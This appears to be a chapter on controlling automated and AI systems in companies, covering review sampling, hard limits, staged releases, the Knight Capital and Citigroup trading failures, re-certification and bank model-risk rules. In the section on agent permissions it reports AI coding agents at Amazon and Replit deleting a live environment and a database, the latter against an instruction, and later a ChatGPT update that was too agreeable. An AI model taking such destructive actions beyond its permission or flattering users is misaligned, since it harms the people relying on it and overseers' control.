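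Courts can find the person to punish when an AI-assisted legal brief contains errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which the judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse". By the time a court imposes a penalty, however, the court and the opposing side have usually spent time looking for cases that don't exist.

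UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools that search real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include a statement verifying that the cited authorities exist. A lawyer who signs without checking can sign that statement too. Requiring lawyers to attach a copy of each cited decision would make it harder to comply without finding the case.

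### Better uses of review time

The three reviewers can do 36 careful checks an hour, and the process owner can choose which outputs they check. Some checks should go to outputs where an error would do the most damage or be hardest to reverse, such as payments to new bank details. The model's confidence is a poor basis for the choice, because a model working from an outdated page can have high confidence in a wrong answer.

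For these outputs, reviewers can decide for themselves before they see the AI's proposal. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers in China, who chose a response to a classroom situation and the reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of answering correctly and 60% lower odds of copying the advice in full. With good advice, the two groups didn't differ significantly, though the study was too imprecise to rule out some loss from judging first. Judging first takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so it is practical only for a small share of a company's outputs.

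Suppose 24 of the 600 outputs need this treatment. The reviewers can spend the remaining 12 checks on a random sample of the other 576. If a common-cause error makes 10% of those outputs wrong and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the outputs they check, the sample has a 63% chance of revealing the fault within an hour and an 86% chance within two. After two hours, about 115 wrong outputs have gone out. If the fault affects only 1% of outputs, the chance of finding it in an eight-hour day is 54%, with about 46 wrong outputs released. Random samples are therefore much better at catching widespread faults than rare ones. They also give the owner an estimate of the overall error rate, which a queue of suspicious cases can't provide.

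The owner can counter the rare-fault problem by planting test errors among the items for review. Cymek describes how airport baggage scanners use software that inserts fake images of weapons, so that screeners see threats more often and stay alert. In an office, two planted errors an hour would use 10 of the 180 available minutes. The software has to remove the planted errors before any payment goes out. They also need to resemble the system's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the obvious ones.

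Planted errors also measure how well the sign-off works, because the owner knows where they are. Each reviewer can find out the same day what they missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that this kind of individual feedback restored the benefit of pairs. If two reviewers separately receive the same 100 planted errors and each misses 20, with 12 missed by both, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The owner can then decide whether a second reviewer is worth the salary. If reviewers catch only 30 of the 100, the owner has to give them fewer items or slow the system down.

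## Sign-off on operating limits

When reviewers can check only 36 of 600 outputs an hour, a company can have a person approve operating limits that software enforces on the rest. That person makes one careful decision in place of thousands of hurried ones, but wrong outputs that stay within the limits still go through.

### Choosing the limits

For software that pays small invoices by itself, the head of accounts payable might combine the £500 and £50,000 caps with other limits:

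| Limit | Example | Error it helps to contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | Pay existing suppliers, but never add one or change bank details | A misread email that redirects a payment |
| Value | £500 per invoice and £50,000 a day | A misplaced decimal point |
| Volume | 400 payments a day, at most two a minute | A loop that pays the same invoice repeatedly |
| Release stage | 5% of invoices in the first week | A fault in a new version |
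| Stop condition | Pause when two suppliers report the same mistake | A fault that the other limits allow |

A cap of £50,000 a day still allows 10,000 wrong payments of £5, so the software also needs a cap on the number of payments. Ten agents with a £50,000 cap each can pay out £500,000 a day between them, so they also need a cap on their combined total.

A *hard limit* blocks an action, and the person or program that hits it can't override it. A *soft limit* shows a warning that the user can dismiss. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never pay more than £500", is weaker than either, because the model can fail to follow it. A payment system with a hard limit of £500 rejects larger payments whatever the model outputs.

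The daily caps should be set a little above the total for the busiest normal day. If the company paid at most £38,000 of small invoices on any day last year, a cap of £50,000 leaves some room. A cap of £20,000 would halt ordinary work, and staff would keep asking for increases until the cap was too high to protect anything.

### Release to 5%, 25% and 100% of cases

A company can limit the damage from a faulty new version by giving it a small share of the work first. Suppose an update to the system that handles 40,000 invoices a day makes 10% of its outputs wrong. A clerk who checks 20 random invoices from the new version each day, and spots four out of five of the errors in them, has about an 80% chance of finding the fault each day.

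If the company applies the update to all invoices at once, 4,000 invoices go wrong each day. The clerk takes 1.25 days on average to find the fault, so the expected exposure is 5,000 faulty invoices. The company could instead apply the update to 5% of invoices on the first day, 25% on the second and 100% from the third, and go back to the old version as soon as she finds a fault.

| Stage | Wrong invoices a day | Chance the fault gets this far | Expected wrong invoices |
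| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4% | 200 |

The last figure is 4% of the 5,000 errors expected once the update handles everything. Total expected exposure is 600 errors, 88% less than with an immediate full release, and the clerk does the same amount of checking each day.

The reduction in errors depends on finding the fault during an early stage. Suppose nobody samples the invoices and the first supplier complains at the end of the fifth day. With one-day stages, the update has been handling every invoice since day three, and 13,200 are wrong. If the first stage had lasted five days, only 1,000 would be wrong. Each stage therefore has to last longer than it normally takes to discover an error.

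Small stages can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among the 2,000 in the first stage. The choice of invoices matters too, because a trial with only British suppliers can't reveal a fault in French tax rates.

Staging also slows down repairs. If the update fixes an old fault that spoils 4,000 invoices a day, releasing it to 5% on the first day still leaves 3,800 spoiled that day. The owner may want a faster route for urgent fixes, but that would leave less time to catch a faulty one.

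### Knight Capital

Electronic trading has the longest record of operating limits, and one of its best-documented failures happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight's software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, traced the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

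Knight's routing software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the software without retesting Power Peg. After that move, nothing would stop the function from sending orders if an order activated it.

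In July 2012, Knight was preparing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed it on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

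The gradual installation offered little protection because the programme that used the new code had not yet begun. The code got its first real test when the market opened on 1 August, with all eight servers in use.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the routing software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. It produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares from 212 customer orders.

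Knight's technology team tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began making the same error because Power Peg was still on them too. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting this one would have stopped the losses from growing, even before anyone understood the fault.

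Knight's unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limit or send alerts. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales, which grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block would have triggered in about a second.

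The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. The weaknesses of second signatures on invoices matter less here because a second technician only has to check whether all eight servers have the right code.

### The US and EU rules for trading systems

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of error, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Under the rule, brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates.

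Brokers must keep these controls under their direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions. National Law Review reports that a broker may hand some regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for itself. A company that rents an AI model could apply the same principle by keeping payment caps in its own systems, where the supplier can't change them.

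The rule also requires a review at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply. Knight had completed both steps a few months before its loss. Its first assessment listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but neither it nor the later reviews considered what would happen if the routing software malfunctioned.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply, but it did not certify that the firm's controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements and all of them believed that Knight complied, so better wording would not have revealed the missing limit.

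Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. It requires firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to control how they deploy them.

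RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality". According to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty algorithm without halting everything else. The invoice software needs the same two abilities. A stop button that only blocks new payments would still let through payments already in the queue.

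Every year, firms must assess and validate their trading systems, including through stress tests, and write a report. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, examines the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. Unlike the US certificate, this process can involve showing the evidence to people who don't run the controls.

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for national supervisors that covers AI in trading. The briefing isn't binding, but the law firm Macfarlanes says ESMA expects firms to consider AI in their yearly assessments. Another law firm, Linklaters, notes ESMA's warning that many small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A company that approves minor edits to an AI system's instructions one at a time faces the same risk.

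### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen accepted either a value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units, creating an order worth $444 billion.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how a missing data feed hid the mistake. Without the feed, the software used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader, who had expected to see 58 million, carried on. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. One warning concerned the basket's total value but gave no figure because the market data was missing.

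| Control | Who or what had to act | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard limits on each stock | Software | Cancelled orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft warnings | Trader | Overrode all of them at once |
| Final screen showing about $196 billion | Trader | Clicked "OK" |
| Checks in the trading software | Software | Rejected $7 billion and later suspended $163 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | Staff covering for an absent team | Did not escalate them |
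| Separate market monitoring | Another team | Sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled |

The trader saw an unexpected position on a risk screen and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it began to trade. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and several European indices had briefly dropped. The firm lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger, but the trading software was designed to spread the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to act.

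In this incident, automatic blocks stopped most of the order, while people dismissed or missed the warnings. A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had capped total basket value since 2013, and by 2022 the cap was $4 billion. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock but none on the total, so a basket of 349 stocks could in theory have reached $698 billion without triggering the value limit.

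One Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in 2022. The PRA also found that traders on another desk had made about 985 changes to a limit between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

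A limit can stop working without anyone changing its value. In January 2021, Citigroup staff asked for some duplicated checks to be switched off, and a software bug disabled other controls as well, including the block on duplicate orders. In May, the system generated more than a million small orders for a single stock. The firm's monitors missed this because the disabled control also produced their alerts, and the exchange spotted the problem instead. A company can catch this kind of failure by regularly sending a harmless test order that the limit should block.

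Citigroup's internal auditors had warned in 2020 that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft limits in some of its equities business. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its audit and compliance staff identified, but called the trading control failures particularly serious because the firm had been warned repeatedly.

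The FCA found better practice more recently in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Many treated a long-established algorithm as new when they took it to another market.

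The weaknesses were mostly in ownership and records. Some firms hadn't documented who was responsible for particular controls, and some had out-of-date policies. Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers sometimes poorly understood how they had been developed. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA says it required formal attestations from two firms to ensure progress. The review covered a small sample and did not measure how many errors the controls prevented.

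### Permissions for agents

Agents often run with more access than they need. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending, was disrupted. According to GeekWire, sources told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

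Amazon disputes that AI was at fault. It says a user had misconfigured access controls, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

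The two accounts differ mainly on what was to blame. If Kiro did delete the environment, a role without permission to delete it would have prevented the disruption, whether the engineer or the agent had the idea. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous no matter who has them, but they are more dangerous when an agent can use them without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

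Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This means a second person approves the access instead of each change an agent proposes. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin later recovered the data.

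Replit's remedy limits what the agent can reach instead of relying on the agent to obey, as Lemkin's instruction did. Volume caps would have helped little, because deleting a database can take a single command. For actions like this, a company can withhold permission, require a person's approval each time, or make the software keep a copy that the agent can't delete.

### Harm without a price or a size

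Every trade has a price and a size, so software can check an order against a limit before it leaves the firm. Traders can also see their positions change within minutes, as the Citigroup trader did. An AI assistant's answer has no similar measure. When the company's assistant gives a clerk the old 30-day deadline for disputing an invoice, the answer is as long as the correct one and costs the same to produce. The loss depends on whether she then drops a valid claim, and the company may never find out.

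Companies can limit things they can count, such as how many letters an AI system sends in a day or the subjects it may discuss. These limits reduce exposure, but a wrong letter about a parking permit counts the same toward them as one that stops someone's disability benefit.

Another option is to watch the pattern of results. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and normally refuses 120, and the process owner sets it to stop if refusals reach 180. This limit would quickly catch a fault that made the system refuse everyone from one region, if enough claims came from there. A fault that made it wrongly refuse 20 people a day would raise the total to only about 140, and after 20 working days 400 people would have been wrongly refused. If the system wrongly refused 50 people a day and wrongly approved 50 others, the total would stay at 120 and the limit would never trigger.

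Spending caps can also miss small errors. If a fault adds £3 of tax to 60 invoices a day, the company overpays £180 a day, far below a daily cap of £50,000. A cap low enough to catch this would stop nearly all legitimate payments. The company therefore needs someone to check a sample of the invoices against the tax rules, even when every payment is within its approved limits.

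## Re-certification

Re-certification requires someone to decide again whether a system may continue to run. A company that approved a £500 payment limit for its invoice software in January was relying on a particular model, tax table and head of accounts payable. By July all three may have changed, while the software keeps paying invoices under the old approval.

### One round of review

Suppose the invoice software is due for its six-monthly review. The process owner gathers the evidence, but the reviewer should be someone who didn't build the system and doesn't benefit from the staff savings. US bank supervisors call this kind of critical review "effective challenge". According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a later copy of guidance from 2011, it depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence.

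The reviewer first looks up the system's owner in the staff directory and asks him to confirm in writing that he still accepts the job. She then compares the approved purpose with what the system has done over the past six months. If the software was approved for matching invoices but buyers have started asking it which suppliers to pay early, that use needs its own approval or has to end.

Next, she records the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools, and runs a fixed test set of stored invoices for which people have worked out the right answers. If a tax rate has changed, she has to update those answers first, or the test will count the old rate as correct. She also breaks down the results by country and type of supplier to find common-cause errors that an average would hide.

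She then checks that every source the system reads still has an owner and a valid review date. She also compares the permissions the system holds with those it has used, because an engineer may have let it edit bank details during installation and never removed the permission.

The incident log comes next, with complaints, emergency stops and overrides, where staff rejected the system's proposal. The FDIC text treats a high override rate as a sign that a model may need revision. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean the system is right or nobody is checking it. Results from planted errors help her tell whether staff are checking.

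Finally, she decides whether to renew, restrict or retire the system. A restriction might lower the limit to £200 or send all French invoices to clerks until engineers fix a fault. Retiring the system includes cancelling its passwords and keys, because an agent removed from the staff menu can keep running. She can refuse renewal only if the company has another way to pay its suppliers, so the review should also confirm that the manual process still works.

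If re-certifying a system takes three working days of staff time, a company that re-certifies 200 systems twice a year needs 1,200 working days a year, or five to six full-time jobs. It can save time by reviewing low-risk systems less often. CDDO's operating model for UK public services uses a quarterly cycle.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the reviewer tests *n* invoices, chosen at random from real work, and finds no errors. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance drops just below 5% at 59 invoices, so she can then say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of outputs are wrong. To say "at most 1%" with the same confidence, she needs 299 invoices without an error.

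If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 299 invoices, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%. At 40,000 invoices a day, that still allows up to 400 errors a day. The test is also hard to pass, because even a system that gets only one in 1,000 invoices wrong has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299. To allow one error in the sample and still support "at most 1%", the reviewer needs to check 473 invoices.

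Finding out whether a system has got worse takes many more cases. If she draws a new sample in each period, the number needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 1% and 2%, the result is about 2,300 invoices in each period. At five minutes per invoice, checking one period's invoices takes about 190 hours.

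A reviewer needs fewer cases if she runs the same stored invoices through both versions. Suppose an update keeps all the old errors and adds new ones, raising the error rate from 1% to 2%. Among 800 stored invoices, about eight right answers would become wrong, and the reviewer has about an 81% chance of seeing at least six new errors. If the versions were equally good, a changed answer would be as likely to be an improvement as a mistake, so six changes would all be mistakes only one time in 64. She needs more cases if the update also corrects some old errors, or if the model's answers vary from run to run.

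However, a stored set will miss a fault in every round if none of its 800 invoices triggers it. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update had made the chatbot too agreeable. The update had done well in testing, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for excessive agreement. The reviewer therefore also needs some fresh cases.

### The wait for the next review

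A fault that starts at a random time goes on for half the review interval, on average, before the next review. With six-monthly reviews, a fault that spoils 50 invoices per working hour would cause about 25,000 errors in the average three months before the next review, even if that review found it immediately.

Small samples make the wait longer. If *T* is the interval and *d* is the chance that a review finds the fault,

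average delay = T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d

The second term is the average time lost to reviews that miss the fault. If a fault affects 1% of invoices, a review of 59 fresh invoices has a 45% chance of including an affected one, so with reviews every six months the average delay is more than ten months. With 299 invoices, the chance rises to 95% and the delay falls to 3.3 months. Cutting the delay much further then requires more frequent reviews.

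### Dates, events and expiry

A company can also start a review when something happens, or let the approval run out automatically.

| Trigger | Example | What it handles well | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Review on 1 January and 1 July | Slow changes that nobody reported | Faults continue until the next date |
| Event | Review after a new model, source, permission, owner or serious complaint | Known changes, before they do much harm | Nobody reviews a change that nobody noticed |
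| Automatic expiry | Permission to pay ends on 30 June unless someone renews it | Forgotten systems and departed owners | A late review can halt necessary work |

The events that trigger re-certification need to be clearly listed, or staff will argue about which changes are large enough to require it. A new permission belongs on the list even when the model stays the same. If invoice software that only proposed payments gains the power to release them, its accuracy on the test set won't change, but a wrong answer will now result in a wrong payment.

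When an approval expires automatically, the software stops if nobody renews it, whereas a missed review date leaves the old approval in force. The company can limit the disruption by sending warnings a month ahead and, on the expiry date, returning the work to clerks instead of stopping all payments. An owner who can extend the date with one click has little reason to do the review, so an extension should be short and need a second person's approval.

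Using all three is usually sensible. Reviews triggered by events cover the changes the company knows about, scheduled reviews cover the rest, and expiry deals with reviews that nobody carries out.

### Changes at the supplier

Event triggers work badly with rented models, because the customer may not know that anything has changed. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three overlapping faults in its own infrastructure that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

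A customer's records would have shown the same model name and version throughout. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. If a customer had run 299 test cases in early August, only two or three on average would have reached the wrong servers, and the answers to those might still have been correct.

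The product around a model can also change. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes it had made since early March. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the code worse. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. A company that uses such a product has to record the product's settings and version as well as the model's name.

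Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which prevents an unexpected upgrade. Choosing a dated version does not protect against faults in the supplier's servers, and it works only until the supplier retires that version. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In August 2025, it announced that it would retire both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. A six-month approval can therefore outlast the model it covers, leaving the customer about two months to test a replacement.

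Contracts can help with deliberate changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks consider contract terms on material changes to AI functions, incident reporting and audit rights. Such terms would have done little in August 2025, because a supplier can't give notice of a fault it hasn't found. The customer's own regular tests are the only protection that doesn't depend on the supplier finding the fault first.

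### US banks and the yearly review

American banks have had one of the longest-running systems of periodic model review. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered models that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

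The agencies wanted banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether it worked as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient. This review could simply confirm earlier work, so it was less demanding than a full validation, in which independent staff examine the model's design, monitor its operation and compare its predictions with actual results. The agencies considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, and also wanted banks to validate material changes. They applied the same expectations to purchased models.

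On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the new text, which differs substantially from the old.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic review | At least yearly for each model | Timing and frequency vary with the model, its purpose and its changes |
| Full validation | Good practice at a fixed interval | No fixed interval |
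| Before first use | Validate, or document why not and add other controls | Generally validate, with controls if an urgent need comes first |
| Simple rules and arithmetic | No express exclusion | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They had already begun to relax the yearly validation cycle. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 bulletin in which the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

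The 2026 definition of a "model" excludes simple rules, which is easier to overlook than the exclusion of AI. A US bank that averaged income by fixed rules, as Robodebt did, could reasonably conclude that the definition did not cover its calculation.

SR 26-2 is also explicitly non-binding. The agencies write that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though they can still act against a violation of law or an unsafe practice that results from poor management of model risk. The wording in FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". The 2011 guidance didn't have the force of law either, but banks had built large review departments around it. In 2021, the agencies adopted rules confirming that supervisory guidance in general lacks the force of law.

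SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to work out suitable controls from their general risk management. In April, the agencies promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for evidence and creates no new rules. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described it as planned on 12 June, as did CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) on 9 July. The agencies don't appear to have published it by mid-November. The FDIC has published a request that mentions AI agents, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as being about the FDIC's own examinations of banks' technology.

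The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the federal government's new name for AI. It creates no new requirements for banks. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when a supplier's updates or new prompts change its behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that examiners may also look at how a bank flags "change and scope drift". The framework bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of failure (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

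### Arguments over SR 26-2

The consultancy KPMG argues that the 2011 approach was too rigid. It says banks spent much of their validation capacity on models that posed little risk, ran some tests mainly as a formality, and designed their yearly reviews to satisfy the guidance. A bank with 1,000 models that spends two days a year on each uses 2,000 days. If only 100 of the models matter much, it could spend ten days on each of those and still save half the time.

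Part of this complaint is about how banks applied the guidance. The agencies had always allowed simpler work for less important models, and a yearly review could be short. But a bank that expects an examiner to ask for 1,000 signed reviews will tend to produce them, and SR 26-2 removes that pressure.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion of generative AI on the grounds that full validation before use is "nearly impossible", because suppliers update their models continuously and staff find new uses for them. It adds that slow approval procedures may leave banks without AI tools to defend themselves against attackers who have no such procedures. It also stresses that banks' other legal duties still apply.

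The difficulty of validating a changing model is a good reason not to rely on one large test before launch, but it doesn't justify having no minimum testing frequency afterwards, because a system that changes more often needs testing more often. Under SR 26-2, a bank can choose to test such a system monthly, but the agencies no longer set a yearly minimum that would apply if the bank chose a poor schedule or forgot to test.

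Critics also object that the agencies left the hardest cases to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this point about AI agents in particular. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

The three agencies are still asking banks how they limit and monitor AI agents and how they can shut them down, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Banks may therefore feel some of the old pressure without knowing exactly what evidence will satisfy an examiner. No published comparison yet shows whether models at US banks have become more or less reliable since April.

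### Certificates under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires re-certification mainly in response to events. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

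If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and described in the original assessment and technical documents don't count as substantial. This avoids a new assessment after every small adjustment, but a broad description could cover changes that nobody has properly tested.

Article 44 adds expiry dates to certificates from *notified bodies*, the outside organisations that assess some systems. A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products covered by Annex I and four years for the uses in Annex III. The notified body can extend it after another assessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements.

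Most Annex III systems will have no such certificate. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess themselves, and Article 44 sets no expiry date for those assessments. The provider must still monitor the system after sale, but a new assessment depends on someone recognising that the system has been substantially modified. Even where a certificate exists, its four-year term is long for a hosted model that the supplier may retire at 60 days' notice.

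### What reviewers of access rights miss

Reviews of user access are the most common form of re-certification. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who work on these reviews. They found problems of scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Reviewers needed to know each user's job and permission history as well as their current permissions.

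A manager with 40 staff who each hold 25 permissions has 1,000 entries to review. This takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, or less than three hours at ten seconds each. Permission names are often technical codes, so she may not know what she is approving. Approving the whole list is easier, because removing a permission that someone needs brings an immediate complaint, while leaving an unnecessary one in place usually has no visible effect.

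Jaferian and colleagues also designed a screen that showed more of this background, and compared it with two existing kinds of review software in an experiment with more than 300 people. Reviewers completed five of the seven tasks faster with the new screen, but their decisions were not reliably better, as they were more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another. The participants were not managers reviewing their own staff. Such managers would know more about the people under review but have less time.

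There are few good measurements of how many unnecessary permissions real managers find. A company can measure this itself by adding obviously unsuitable permissions to test accounts. If it adds 20 and managers approve 15, the review catches only a quarter. The company can also shorten the list managers review by automatically removing permissions unused for six months, unless the manager asks to keep them. Emergency permissions need an exception because they may still be needed after a year without use.

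AI agents make these lists longer, and managers can't rely on personal knowledge of the agents. A manager may remember that a colleague changed departments in March, but is much less likely to remember that a payment agent stopped needing access to the order database.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a test of whether a legally required yearly review works. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

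The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20 divided by 25, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the yearly audit does not decide whether a tool stays in use. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a discrimination claim.

Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rules cover only tools that largely determine or override a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that hasn't published an audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

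The number of violations found depends heavily on who checks. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also relied mainly on complaints, but received very few. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they are poorly placed to complain.

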